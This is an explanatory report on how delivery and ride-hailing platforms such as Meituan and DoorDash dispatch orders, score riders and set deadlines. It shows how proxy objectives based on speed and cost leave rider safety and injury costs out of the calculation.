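# Delivery and ride-hailing dispatch algorithms: what happens to workers when speed and cost are the measures

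## How app-based delivery works, and what a proxy objective is

In app-based delivery, a customer orders a meal or other goods on a phone, and a platform company's software finds someone nearby to deliver them. That person, called a rider, usually travels by e-bike or scooter. Ride-hailing works the same way for passengers, and the worker is called a driver. In both trades, software does much of what a human dispatcher or shift manager used to do. It assigns each job to a worker (known as dispatch), sets or predicts how long the job should take, and calculates the pay.

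The largest market is China, where more than 10 million people deliver for the platforms, according to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026). Li (2025), in *Ease the 'Electronic Whip' on Couriers*, put the number of customers at 545 million. Meituan, the biggest company, handled around 90 million orders a day in mid-2025, according to KrASIA's *Meituan scrambles on “Super Saturday”*. Order counts swung that year because of a price war between the platforms. Meituan announced that it had handled more than 150 million orders on a single day in July, according to iTiger's *Key Metrics Where Taobao Flash Sales Nears Meituan's Scale* (2025). As the discounts shrank, J.P. Morgan put the whole industry at 151 million orders a day in September and 145 million in October, according to iTiger's *Food Delivery Battle Enters Second Half* (2025). Meituan's main rivals are JD.com and Ele.me,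 which now trades as Taobao Instant Commerce.

### One order, from tap to door

The customer picks a restaurant, usually within about three kilometres, and pays. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (Chen, Lan and colleagues, 2022) describes what happens next on one of the two big Chinese platforms. An algorithm assigns the order to a nearby rider, whose app shows the restaurant's address and the customer's. The rider collects the food, hands it over, marks the order complete in the app, and earns a fee. The software also sets a deadline for the order, typically about half an hour after the customer placed it, and shows the customer an arrival estimate close to that deadline.

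The half hour allowed for an order starts when the customer places it, so it covers both cooking and delivery. One rider told researchers that if the restaurant cooks for 5 minutes, 25 remain for the delivery, and if it cooks for 29, one remains. To save time, the software sends riders out before the food is ready. *Potential-Based Greedy Matching for Dynamic Delivery Pooling* (2025) uses Meituan data in which riders took an average of 10.1 minutes from accepting an order to picking it up. The average was longest at noon on Tuesdays, at 12 minutes.

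The lunch rush strains the system. Chen and colleagues found that in Beijing in late 2021, the hour before midday had more than four times the hourly average number of orders. Riders then carry several meals at once (one told the researchers of carrying up to eight or nine, and as many as twelve in special circumstances), and a slow kitchen delays the other meals in the box.

The four parties to each order want different things. The customer wants hot food soon, for a small fee. The restaurant wants a rider at the counter when the dish is done. The rider wants to earn as much per hour as possible and to get home uninjured. The platform wants the customer to order again, and it needs some margin on the delivery. That margin is a few tenths or even hundredths of a yuan per order, according to 每经网's *补贴泡沫出清后增长超预期 美团三季报验证高质量修复成色* (2026), an article on the website of the newspaper *National Business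 Daily*. But at 90 million orders a day, a tenth of a yuan per order adds up to 9 million yuan (about $1.3 million) a day, so even small savings in time and distance can justify a lot of engineering.

Time and distance are also what the platform can measure. According to *A Survey on Service Route and Time Prediction in Instant Delivery* (2023), the standard record of a delivery task holds the times when the rider accepted and finished it, and the start and end of the required time window. The Indian delivery data in *Gigs with Guarantees* (2022) add GPS traces and each restaurant's average preparation time. Meituan has released a research sample of 654,343 offers to 4,955 riders over eight days in October 2022, with coordinates, timestamps and whether the rider accepted. The sample leaves out pay, which Meituan presumably records, so *Pricing, bundling, and driver behavior in crowdsourced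 delivery* (2025) estimates it from published averages. Meituan also counts customer complaints, and its *2025 Annual Report* lists 1,158,524 for the year. No timestamp directly records a rider's exhaustion or a near miss at a junction.

### Who the riders are, and who pays when one gets hurt

Chinese platforms use two kinds of rider. Station riders belong to a local depot, which a contracting agency often runs for the platform. They work a fixed area, must meet the station's minimums for time online and number of orders, and cannot refuse orders the software assigns them. Crowdsourced riders log in when they like and may refuse orders. Chen and colleagues compared the two groups using one platform's records of 100,000 Beijing riders from September to December 2021. The daily figures below count only days on which a rider made at least one delivery.

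| | Station riders | Crowdsourced riders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all riders | 37.1% | 62.9% |
| Share of all orders | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| Median orders per day | 25–30 | 5–10 |
| Median hours per day | 5–5.5 | 1–1.5 |
| Median on-time rate | 90–100% | 50–60% |
| Basis of the fee | per order | distance |

So most riders do this work only casually, and the minority for whom it looks much more like a job deliver most of the meals. The hours are somewhat uncertain because Chen and colleagues describe them in one place as time spent on the platform and in another as delivery time, so it is unclear whether they include time spent waiting for orders.

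The right to refuse may also matter less than it sounds. Riders in Meituan's 2022 sample accepted 89.1% of offers, and nearly a third of them never declined one in eight days. They may have liked the offers or worried about how a refusal would affect the next one, but the acceptance data don't show which. Station riders have a limited way to hand off orders instead. In 2021 they could post up to three orders a day for colleagues to take, but any order not taken within three minutes came back to them.

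Both groups earn piece pay, a fee for each delivery and no wage for the time in between. One station rider told Chen and colleagues that a 100-yuan fine for a bad review took a dozen deliveries to earn back, which implies about eight yuan a delivery. A slow restaurant therefore costs the rider money even when the order arrives on time.

Platforms mostly treat riders much like contractors, self-employed people who sell a service one job at a time. JD.com, one exception, signs labour contracts with its full-time riders and pays their full social insurance. Meituan pays statutory social insurance for its full-time employees but gives riders a separate, more limited set of benefits.

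The distinction matters most when a rider gets hurt. An employer ordinarily insures its staff against injury at work, so accidents add to its costs. In China that insurance has generally required an employment relationship, which many riders lack because they work for several platforms or move between them. Without the insurance, the rider, the family or the public health system has to bear the hospital bill and the months of lost work. The platform pays by the delivery, so it owes no sick pay, and its software can offer the next order to someone else. Xinhua, China's state news agency, describes a 24-year-old rider in Ningxia, Cai Daizhu, who badly injured a knee less than a month into the job and spent nearly half a year recovering. If Cai had to bear the losses from that injury alone, almost none of them would appear in a platform's accounts.

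Cai did not have to, because China's newer insurance scheme requires only that the worker was carrying out a platform order when injured. Riders pay nothing towards it. Cai qualified for about 28,000 yuan (roughly $4,140) and could also seek reimbursement for further medical costs. The government began a pilot in 2022 and took the scheme nationwide on 1 July 2026. It now covers every rider and order on Meituan, according to Meituan's *Announcement of the Results* (2026). For most of the industry's history, then, platforms' accounts largely left out the cost of injuries, and they have only recently begun to include it.

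### Proxy objectives, Goodhart's law and external costs

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what people want from it. People want a delivery service to bring decent food reasonably soon, at a fair price, without anyone getting hurt, but that is hard to specify precisely. Software that has to assign about 200 orders a minute at lunchtime, as in the Meituan sample, needs something it can calculate. The share of orders delivered before their deadline is easy to calculate, and it is connected to good service because cold, late meals make customers unhappy. Using a proxy is not wrong in itself, and a platform of this size could hardly run without several.

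A measure tends to stop tracking its aim once people use it as a target. This observation is called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. In app-based delivery, riders tap a button to mark an order complete. If nothing depends on the tap, its timing is a good record of when the food arrived. Once lateness carries a penalty (a fine, lost points or fewer orders), a rider stuck waiting for a lift has a reason to tap early. The on-time rate then rises, but no meal arrives any sooner. On the platform that Chen and colleagues studied, stations warned newcomers not to cheat on deliveries, and a premature tap could cost a rider several hundred yuan even when it was an accident, with no way to undo it. This suggests that early tapping was common enough to police, but doesn't show how common it was.

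An external cost is harm that falls on someone other than the party whose decision caused it. Wang Haisu of the Shanghai traffic police told Li that the algorithm's effect on delivery times and pay assessments led riders to run red lights and ride against traffic. If Wang is right, a pedestrian whom a hurrying rider knocks down is paying part of the price of somebody's quick lunch. (One officer's account cannot settle whether deadlines cause crashes.)

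A hypothetical example shows why it matters who pays for injuries. Suppose that cutting two minutes from the deadline earns the platform an extra 0.10 yuan per order in repeat business but adds 0.15 yuan per order in expected injury costs. The combined result is a loss of 0.05 yuan per order. A platform that pays none of the injury costs still gains 0.10 yuan, and one that pays a third of them gains 0.05 yuan, so both shorten the deadline. The shorter deadline stops being profitable only when the platform's share of the injury costs reaches two thirds.

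The new insurance scheme appears to shift some of this cost to the company. In November 2026, Meituan's managers told investors that profit per food order had slipped between the second and third quarters, which they attributed to summer bonuses for riders and the nationwide injury insurance. 每经网's report of the call gives no breakdown between the two, and by September profit per order was already above the second-quarter average. The insurance would give the company a reason to lengthen deadlines only if the premium rose with injuries. If the premium is a flat charge per order, it costs the same under a tight deadline as under a loose one, so the calculation in the previous paragraph does not change.

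### Three ways for a measure to go wrong

Complaints about dispatch software can have causes other than bad metrics. Quite different faults can leave a rider late, fined and frightened, and fixing one may do nothing about another.

A proxy measure may track its aim badly. A platform might use the on-time rate to judge how reliable a rider is, but the rate is also affected by slow kitchens, crowded lifts and housing compounds that ban e-bikes. All 15 riders whom Chen and colleagues interviewed brought up slow restaurants. The platform let a rider report a slow restaurant up to twice, for six extra minutes each time, but the extra time applied only to that order, and the other meals in the box kept their old deadlines. This mismatch can arise without anyone cheating, and better data would fix much of it. The platform could log when the food was ready and stop counting the wait against the rider.

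A dispatch objective may leave out someone's interests even when everything it tracks is measured accurately. The food can arrive on time, with a correct log and a pleased customer, after the rider has run two red lights. Weng and Yu (2021), in *Labor-right Protecting Dispatch of Meal Delivery Platforms*, argued that dispatch policies in general served mainly to satisfy customers or reduce the number of riders needed, which led to wasted hours and risky driving. They offered this as motivation for a new algorithm and did not measure it, so it is best read as two engineers' assessment. Their algorithm addresses the problem they described by minimizing riders' waiting time, with a guaranteed level of customer service as a constraint. More accurate sensors would not correct an objective that leaves riders out, and could make the problem worse if more precise deadlines removed the extra time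 that had let riders stop at red lights.

People may also learn to game the measure, improving the number without improving what it stands for, as with the early tap. Several riders told Chen and colleagues that they tried to work faster because they believed a good on-time record brought more orders. A rider who does this honestly is giving the platform what it is aiming for, so any resulting harm should be attributed to the aim rather than to gaming.

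All of these faults can occur in a single lunchtime. A kitchen runs twenty minutes late and the on-time rate counts the delay against the rider, the platform bears little of the risk if the rider speeds, and the rider taps "complete" while still in the lobby. It takes evidence to establish which of these faults occurred on real platforms, how people discovered them, and what finally changed the software. In China, the public argument took off in 2020, when the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation of shrinking deadlines. The system behind those deadlines starts with a matching score, which Meituan uses to rank riders for each order.

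## How the dispatch system scores riders and assigns orders

*Meituan’s Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World’s Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest public account of Meituan's dispatch system. It describes the algorithms and the gains that the company credits to them. Twenty of the 23 authors worked at Meituan and the other three at Tsinghua University. The paper is a good guide to how dispatch works because the people who built the system wrote it, but its results deserve more caution because the company is evaluating its own system.

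At first, experienced dispatchers at Meituan assigned orders by hand. The company then introduced software that took orders one at a time and gave each to the rider who seemed best at that moment. As order numbers grew, service got worse and the calculation took too long. The next version handled all the orders in a small area together, and the one in use since 2019 covers a whole city at once.

Every 30 seconds, in each city, this software collects the new orders and the available riders. It predicts the route each rider would follow with a new order added, gives each pairing of rider and order a matching score, and searches for the set of pairings with the best total score. It has less than 10 seconds to finish, because the riders keep moving while it calculates.

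### Predicting the rider's route

A rider carrying three meals may have dozens of ways to visit the remaining restaurants and customers, and the route affects when each meal arrives. In an example from Liang and colleagues, one route finishes at 11:50 and another, for the same rider and orders, finishes at 12:05. The software therefore has to predict the route before it can score a rider for a new order. In the hour before midday, it makes this calculation more than 48.3 million times a minute.

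The dispatch system starts by sorting the orders by estimated arrival time and inserting their stops into the route one by one. Then it tries to improve the route by moving a late delivery earlier or one with time to spare later. The rider must collect each meal before delivering it and cannot carry more than the box holds. This method finds the best possible route within 10 milliseconds in 97% of cases.

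Meituan changed how it defined the best route. Its engineers first wrote the objective by hand, as a mixture of distance and lateness, but riders often took routes other than those it favoured, which made the predictions unreliable. The engineers then switched to inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward and the software learns by trial and error how to earn a lot of it. The inverse method starts from behaviour (here, the routes that riders took in the past) and looks for the reward that best explains it.

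The cost of a route r is a weighted sum, g(r) = θ·G(r). G(r) is a list of the route's features and θ is a list of weights. The features describe distance, time, the complexity of the route and the rider's own route preferences. The model then gives each route a probability:

P(r) = e^(−g(r)) / Z

Z is the sum of e^(−g) over all the candidate routes, which makes the probabilities add up to one. If a rider has two possible routes, with g values of 1 and 2, the model gives the first a probability of 73%. Training adjusts the weights to make the routes riders took as probable as possible. The candidates are the routes the search tried, from a few to about a hundred for each case, and they include the route the rider took more than 90% of the time.

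This is a sensible way to predict what riders will do but a poor way to find out what they would like to do, because the historical routes come from people working under deadlines and piece pay. A rider who crosses the district to save one order from a late penalty leaves the same record as one who enjoys the trip. Liang and colleagues nonetheless describe the most probable route as the one the rider prefers. The model also treats a route as a sequence of stops, so it has no feature for what happened between them, and running a red light appears, if at all, as a slightly faster delivery.

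### From a route to a matching score

Once the software has a route, it can calculate the effect of giving this order to this rider. The time score measures how far past its deadline the order would arrive. The distance score measures how many extra kilometres the rider would travel. Liang and colleagues give these two as examples but do not publish a complete list of the scores or their weights, so nobody outside the company can recompute a real assignment from the paper. They also describe maximizing the matching score in one place and minimizing it in another. The scores are easiest to understand as penalties, where lower is better.

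The main difficulty is that nobody knows when the food will be ready. A rider who looks punctual if every kitchen keeps to its usual time may be very late if one of them is slow. The software therefore draws a sample of possible cooking times for each restaurant on the route and calculates a score for each draw. It combines the results as follows:

f = (1 − α)·fᵉ + α·fʳ

Here fᵉ is the average over all the draws and fʳ is the average over only the worst of them, a measure that financial analysts call conditional value-at-risk. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the bad cases count. (The paper's text swaps the labels of fᵉ and fʳ at one point, but the method it goes on to describe and the notation in its appendix both agree with the definitions given here.)

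Suppose the software draws ten sets of cooking times. With Rider X, the order arrives on time in eight of them and 10 minutes late in two, so it is 2 minutes late on average. With Rider Y, it arrives 3 minutes late every time. If α is 0, only the average matters, so X gets the order. If α is 0.5 and fʳ covers the worst two draws, X's score becomes 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 and Y's stays at 3, so Y gets the order.

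Meituan's software chooses a new α every 30 minutes. A statistical model estimates how each candidate value would affect measures such as the on-time rate and travel distance under current conditions, and the software picks the value with the most promising estimate. Its choices tend to be more cautious in the lunch rush and in extreme weather. In tests in nine cities, each lasting at least two weeks, this adjustment raised the on-time rate by 0.27 percentage points and cut average travel distance by 1.20%.

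"Risk" here means the chance of a bad delivery result, chiefly a late one, and the method as described varies only the cooking times. When a storm arrives and α goes up, the system becomes more likely to assign the order to the rider whose worst case is least late. This may also help riders, since someone with time to spare has less reason to hurry. But the formula has no term for wet roads or tired riders.

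### How the weights adjust themselves

The software also has to decide how much a late minute should count against an extra kilometre. A fixed exchange rate works badly, because the lunch rush and the middle of the afternoon produce very different numbers. Meituan's answer is to compare each objective with a target and to raise the weight on whichever is falling behind:

η(t+1) = γ·max(δ, 0) + (1 − γ)·η(t)

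η(t) is the weight on an objective in the current dispatch round, δ is the gap between the target and the current value, and γ sets how quickly the weight responds. Take γ = 0.3, a current weight of 0.01 and a gap of 0.03. The new weight is 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.016. If the gap stays at 0.03, the weight keeps climbing towards 0.03. If the objective then meets its target, the gap counts as zero and the weight shrinks by 30% a round. With a round every 30 seconds, it would be down to about a quarter of its value in two minutes.

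The weight is a running average of recent shortfalls. In tests in five cities, the method raised the on-time rate by 0.33 percentage points and reduced average travel distance by 0.92%.

The software sets targets for each city and time of day by filtering noise out of past results, averaging them and adding an offset. Managers can adjust the offset, and a larger one gives an objective more weight, so the targets partly reflect a business judgement about how much punctuality matters. If the company keeps updating the averages, a positive offset could also make the targets rise over time, because each improvement would feed into the average used for the next target. The paper does not say how often the averages are updated, so this is only a possibility.

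Under this scheme, an objective can gain weight only if someone measures it and sets a target for it. The system can give lateness more weight within 30 seconds, but a run of injuries in the same district would not change the weights unless someone had included injuries among the objectives.

### Batching, and solving the assignment

The last step, assigning orders to riders, would have a fast, exact solution as a standard problem if each rider carried one meal, but it is much harder because riders carry several at once, sometimes as many as five in the noon peak. With N riders and N orders, the number of possible pairings grows roughly with N² when each rider takes one order, and with N⁶ when each can take up to five. For N = 100, that is about ten thousand pairings in the first case and a trillion in the second.

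The software cannot avoid this by scoring orders separately and adding up the results. Delivering two meals from one restaurant to the same office tower takes hardly more distance than delivering one, while two meals going in opposite directions may be fine individually but unworkable together. Good combinations are also easier to find when there are more orders to combine. *Potential-Based Greedy Matching for Dynamic Delivery Pooling* estimates from Meituan's public data that the software would have about 130 orders to work with on average if the company held each order for one minute.

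Meituan makes the problem manageable by assigning orders in rounds. In each round, the software assigns only some of the orders, at most one to a rider, and can solve that smaller problem exactly. A machine-learning model decides which orders go first. The engineers trained it to imitate a slower offline search that finds very good answers. On a nationwide sample of data from 2021, this method improved assignments by 5% to 10%, measured by Meituan's own scores.

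To decide which orders belong together, the engineers interviewed experienced riders and watched them work. They found that riders grouped orders more flexibly than a simple rule about nearby addresses would. They then trained a graph neural network, a model that learns from connections between things, on those riders' delivery records. The model scores trips that skilled riders often combined as similar, and the software treats them as candidates for one batch. The system does draw on riders' knowledge of efficient routes, but it leaves aside what they may know about which routes are dangerous or exhausting.

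Plans can fail after an order is assigned, for instance when a kitchen falls behind. Each minute, the software checks whether moving an uncollected order to another rider would help. If so, the app asks the current rider and then the proposed replacement, and either can decline. Riders can also start a reassignment. In June 2022, about 1% of all orders were reassigned this way, and the decline rate was 30%. An earlier trial in ten cities cut delivery time for reassigned orders by more than a minute.

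### An invented assignment

A small example with made-up numbers shows the effect of the choice of terms. Suppose the software has one order and two riders, and it gives each pairing a penalty of 1 point for each minute late plus 2 points for each extra kilometre.

| | Rider A | Rider B |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes late | 0 | 1 |
| Extra distance | 0.8 km | 0.6 km |
| Average speed needed | 27 km/h | 18 km/h |
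| Cost: lateness and distance | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Cost with a charge for speed | 2.8 | 2.5 |

When the formula counts only lateness and distance, the software gives the order to rider A, who scores 1.6 against the other rider's 2.2. It measures everything in its formula correctly and chooses the lower score. A will arrive on time by riding at 27 km/h through lunchtime traffic.

Adding a penalty of 0.1 for each km/h above 15 raises A's score by 1.2, to 2.8, and B's by 0.3, to 2.5. B now has the lower score and gets the order, and the customer waits one more minute. B would get the order only if the penalty were above about 0.07 per km/h.

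Setting a penalty for danger is awkward because it requires deciding how many minutes of lateness are equivalent to a given amount of danger. Leaving the penalty out has the same effect as setting it to zero. Platforms later tried methods that include safety.

### What Meituan gained, and what it did not measure

Liang and colleagues compare 2022 with 2019, the year the citywide system went into use.

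| Measure | Change, 2019 to 2022 |
|---|---|
| Average time from order to delivery | −20.96% |
| Average distance a rider travels per order | −23.77% |
| Orders per full-time rider per day | +109.63% |
| Average wait at the restaurant | −16.0% |
| Costs associated with payments to riders | about −$0.23 billion a year |

These are large changes, but it is hard to know how much of them the software caused. Over the same period, daily orders in the summer peak doubled to about 60 million. When orders are denser, the next restaurant is closer, so riders travel less per order even if the algorithm stays the same. The paper has no comparison group for the overall figures. It reports controlled tests of two components, the changing α and the changing weights, and each cut travel distance by only about 1%. The other components must have added something, but the tests don't justify crediting the whole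 23.77% to the algorithms.

The rise in orders per full-time rider is also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report hours worked. Riders could be getting better batches, waiting less, riding faster or working longer days. If the average reduction in distance per order applied to full-time riders, more than twice as many orders at about three quarters of the distance would mean riding roughly 60% more kilometres a day. Their daily risk on the road may therefore have risen even if the risk per order fell.

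The financial saving is $0.64 million a day, or about one US cent per order. Liang and colleagues link it to what Meituan pays riders. This does not show that riders earned less, because they also delivered more and the paper gives no figures for their earnings.

None of the paper's stated objectives or reported benefits measures injuries, crashes or fatigue. Safety comes up once, near the beginning, where the paper says that riders want decent wages "in a safe and stable environment". A few pages later, when it explains what the dispatch objectives should balance, it mentions only wages as a goal for riders. The paper is more detailed about carbon savings, which its appendix estimates by counting the calories that a 70-kilogram cyclist burns per kilometre on an e-bike.

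The company knew of the danger. He Renqing, who co-wrote the paper, led Meituan's logistics team when the platform had about 500,000 riders. He said at the time that he worried about "the dangers that arise when employees receive orders", according to KrASIA's *The process of food delivery services*, an article about the hazard of riders using their phones on the road. The paper shows how the engineers defined success when they presented the system to their profession, but the production system may contain terms that the paper leaves out, and Meituan may well have kept injury records in another department.

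Meituan gave the general public a similar explanation. After the government urged platforms to improve working conditions, the company described dispatch as a search for the best combination of rider availability, time and distance, according to Pandaily's *Meituan Unveils Algorithm Rules for Food Delivery Order Allocation*. The company also acknowledged that a weak signal, for example around a viaduct, can hide a rider's true position and lead to an order the rider cannot deliver in time; better positioning would fix this.

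Hema, Alibaba's grocery chain, has published an explanation of its delivery algorithm that lists riders' workload as a factor, along with time, distance and route. Hema says that the shortest time is not the goal and that new riders get easier deliveries. The explanation shows that a dispatch objective can include workload, but not how much workload counts at Hema, because it gives no formula or weights.

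### Changing the objective during COVID-19

Meituan has changed what its dispatch system optimizes at least once, in response to severe COVID-19 outbreaks. Demand for deliveries jumped in many Chinese cities while the number of riders fell, so orders went undelivered and a considerable number were cancelled. Ranking riders by punctuality was of limited use in these conditions because hardly any of them could deliver on time.

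The company switched its objective from delivering orders on time to completing them, even if late, and gave punctuality less weight in dispatch. It also stopped riders from making what Liang and colleagues call "irresponsible refusals". The researchers report a better experience for customers, restaurants and riders, but give no figures. It is unclear how riders felt about losing some of their freedom to refuse orders during an epidemic.

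In an emergency, Meituan loosened the pressure for speed across an enormous network that was already running. This is evidence that the objective was adjustable, contrary to the common defence that such pressure is built into the service. But the change also suited the company, since a late order brings in revenue and a cancelled one does not, so it is only weak evidence that Meituan would adjust the objective at its own expense.

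### What learned dispatch rewards

In Meituan's 2024 account, machine learning mostly supports a conventional optimizer by predicting routes or narrowing the search. Researchers have also tried using reinforcement learning to train software that makes the dispatch decisions itself. Such software can discover strategies that no engineer wrote down, so the reward it is trained to maximize is especially important.

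An early example is *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for the Meal Delivery Problem* (2021). Its reward for an assignment is 45 minus the delivery time in minutes, so a 20-minute delivery scores 25 and a 61-minute delivery scores −16. Each minute saved adds a point, however fast the delivery already is, whereas a lateness penalty would not reward arriving ten minutes before the deadline over arriving one minute before. There is also a small penalty for moving an idle rider unnecessarily, but none for leaving the rider idle, just as a platform that pays by the delivery pays nothing for waiting time.

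*Data-Driven Optimization for Meal Delivery* (Auad, Lagos and Lagos, 2025) uses the sample of Meituan data from October 2022 to simulate a city at about a tenth of the real scale, with some 600 orders and 55 riders a day. None of the three researchers worked for Meituan, and they tested their method only in simulation. The method's reward subtracts 4 for each unit of time that an order is late, 1 for each unit of distance and 16 for each order lost because no rider took it in time.

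The software learned to hold some orders back until a better-placed rider became free. This reduced total cost by about 12% compared with a simple rule that assigned each order at the lowest immediate cost. The best version, which also used a more elaborate search, raised the share of orders delivered on time from 74.2% to 79.7%.

Auad and colleagues include the time since a rider started work in their model, label it "fatigue", and use it to predict whether the rider will accept an offer. Fatigue isn't part of the reward, so the model accounts for the chance that a tired rider will turn down an order but adds no penalty when a tired rider accepts one.

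Some of the training runs failed badly. With certain settings, the software learned to postpone so many orders that travel costs fell by up to 96%, while penalties for late and lost orders rose to around twenty times their former level. Nobody would deploy that software, because the researchers could see in their results that the total cost had risen sharply. But the results didn't measure the strain on riders, so software that cut costs by wearing them out would have looked like a success.

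In the simulation, making riders 10% more likely to log in cut total cost by 44%, far more than any of the algorithms did, and raised the on-time share to 93%. Doubling the likelihood added little more. The simulated city was evidently on the edge of a rider shortage, so the exact figure would not apply to a real city. The reward also includes no penalty for the extra riders' time, so if they spend much of the day waiting unpaid, the improvement in punctuality comes partly at their expense.

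*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026) describes software that the American company DoorDash uses to adjust its live dispatch system. The existing optimizer still assigns the orders, but about every 20 seconds, a small neural network raises or lowers the weight on speed for each store by up to 20%. A lower weight makes the optimizer more likely to give one rider several orders. The network's only inputs are how many deliveries are outstanding, how scarce riders are nearby and how long riders are waiting at the store.

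The reward Wu and colleagues use falls as delivery time, measured from order to doorstep, and the rider's excess time increase. Excess time is how much longer the rider takes between accepting an order and delivering it than a direct trip from restaurant to customer would take. It comes closer to representing riders' interests than any other term in these rewards. It includes waiting at the restaurant and detours for other orders, but not the unpaid time between jobs. Wu and colleagues set the weight on delivery time at 0.9 because that gave a balanced mix of decisions in earlier tests, rather than deriving it from what a minute is worth to a customer or a rider.

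DoorDash then ran a two-week experiment in about 4,000 regions, randomly assigning each region to the old or new method every two hours. The share of deliveries in batches rose by about half a percentage point, from 47.5%. Riders' active time fell by 1.3 seconds per delivery, out of more than 19 minutes, and their waiting time at restaurants fell by 0.9 seconds. Delivery times did not change significantly. The experiment is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than Meituan's comparison of 2022 with 2019, but the effect it found is much smaller, though saving a second per delivery may still be worthwhile over very many orders.

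Wu and colleagues recommend that companies using such systems monitor riders' waiting times and workload. Their reward has no term for injuries, and they do not report injuries as an outcome.

DoorDash's reward measures delivery time from when the customer orders. Meituan's time score and the simulation by Auad and colleagues measure lateness from a deadline, which the dispatch software receives from a separate prediction. If the company makes that deadline five minutes earlier, a rider who would have arrived exactly on time is counted as five minutes late for the same ride.

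## How delivery deadlines are set, and why they became shorter

A delivery deadline begins as a forecast. DoorDash shows customers an estimated arrival time before they order, according to Lu's *Improving ETA Prediction Accuracy for Long-tail Events* (2021). If the estimate is too early, the customer eats late and may complain. The big Chinese platforms also use such an estimate to set the rider's deadline, so an estimate that is five minutes too early can cost the rider money.

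### Building an arrival estimate

The forecast has to cover all the time from order to delivery, including cooking, the rider's trip to the restaurant, the wait at the counter, the ride to the customer's building and the climb to the right floor. It also depends on the number of orders and the number of riders available to deliver them. For that reason, engineers at Alibaba, which owns Ele.me, consider it harder than an ordinary travel-time forecast, according to Alibaba Cloud's *How AI Predicts Food Delivery Times*.

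Travel time is probably the easiest part of a delivery to forecast. Uber describes a common method, in which software divides the road network into short segments, estimates the travel time for each, finds the fastest route and adds up the times along it. A machine-learning model trained on past trips then corrects the total. If the total is 9 minutes but similar trips have usually taken 2 minutes longer than estimated, the corrected forecast is 11 minutes.

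Cooking time is harder to estimate. Wang Shengyao, an algorithm specialist at Meituan, has said that even the records of completed orders seldom show how long a restaurant took, according to Lai Youxuan's *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System* (2020), the *Renwu* magazine investigation. A pickup time shows that the food was ready by then, but it could have been sitting on the counter for ten minutes. For the last stretch of the delivery, Meituan studies how quickly riders reach low and high floors. Even so, there are what Lu calls long-tail events, large delays that happen regularly but are hard to predict for any particular order.

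Meituan's first forecasting model was a linear regression, which adds up the effects of different factors. DoorDash used decision trees, which sort orders into groups through a series of yes-or-no tests. Both companies later adopted neural networks, which can learn more complicated patterns (Meituan, *Deep Learning-Based ETA Estimation*; Jiang, Xu and colleagues, *Precision in Motion*, 2024).

The engineers also have to decide which mistakes are worse. Meituan trained its model with an asymmetric loss, a formula that penalizes errors in one direction more than errors in the other, to favour early arrivals. Suppose that each minute by which the forecast is too short counts twice as much as each minute by which it is too long (the ratio is invented, but the same arithmetic works for any ratio). The best forecast is then the time by which two thirds of similar deliveries arrive. With equal penalties,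 it would be the time by which half arrive. So if a platform uses the forecast as a deadline, the choice of loss largely determines how many riders will be late, even when the model works perfectly. Meituan also adjusts the model's output with business rules.

*UME*, a technical paper about international delivery platforms, lists customer satisfaction, better dispatch and control of operating costs as commercial reasons to forecast delivery times accurately at the checkout. A customer choosing between two apps may prefer the one that promises dinner in 28 minutes, though the rider would rather have 40.

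Meituan sometimes showed customers an earlier delivery time than it showed riders. A crowdsourced rider whom Lai calls Xiao Lin had about ten minutes left on an order when the customer complained that it was already late. When they compared phones, the customer's app showed a time ten minutes earlier than his. A screenshot in the investigation shows a larger gap, with 19:12 for the customer and 19:45 for the rider. Xiao Lin told Lai that he had called Meituan about this every month for almost four years, and that the agents always suggested he tell the customer that the earlier time was only an expected one.

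An estimate can also include more slack. The grocery chain Hema bases its estimates on the number of boxes and orders a rider is carrying, the type of order, the weather and road conditions. It says it allows extra time for traffic restrictions, bad weather and difficult terrain, but doesn't say how much.

### Meituan's four estimates

Meituan published an outline of how it sets delivery deadlines in September 2021, after public criticism and new government guidelines. The software calculates four delivery times for each order and uses the longest, according to Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021). One is a machine-learned estimate, and Meituan calls the other three protection times. The minutes in this table are invented.

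| Time | What it takes into account | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learned estimate | Details of the order, local supply and demand | 31 min |
| City protection time | Geography, traffic, epidemic controls | 33 min |
| Segment protection time | Usual length of each step, including cooking and both trips | 36 min |
| Distance protection time | Mainly distance | 34 min |

The rider in this example gets 36 minutes, and would still get 36 if the machine-learned estimate fell to 27 because riders had started to hurry.

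How much protection this gives depends on how Meituan calculates the other three times. If it bases the distance time on a fixed, lawful speed, that time will not change however fast riders go. But the segment time reflects how long each step typically takes, and if "typically" means an average of recent trips, riders who hurry will shorten that time too. Caixin's account of the outline does not include values, updating rules, or how often each of the four times is the longest. It also describes the method as of 2021, after most of the shortening that riders complained about.

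### What *Renwu* found

The *Renwu* team spent about half a year on the investigation, published on 8 September 2020. They interviewed nearly 30 riders under pseudonyms, along with station managers, sociologists and others involved in deliveries. They also read the companies' technical articles and twice visited a business district in Shanghai to see whether riders obeyed a police rule about wearing numbered vests. The platforms' algorithm teams refused to talk about the system, which one Meituan engineer called a company secret. Chuang (2020), a left-wing journal about China, published an English translation two months later, when the original Weibo link had 3.16 million views. The investigation is good evidence of what riders and managers experienced, but much weaker evidence of how the software worked.

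Jin Zhuangzhuang, who managed a Meituan delivery station for three years, told *Renwu* that he received three notices from the platform to speed up between 2016 and 2019. The longest time allowed for a 3-kilometre delivery was 60 minutes in 2016, 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Riders also noticed shorter deadlines. Zhu Dahe, who had delivered for Ele.me in Beijing for two years, had never had less than 32 minutes for a 2-kilometre order until October 2019, when the app gave him 30. Around the same time, a long-distance Meituan rider in Chongqing found that the time allowed for orders of similar length had fallen from 50 minutes to 35.

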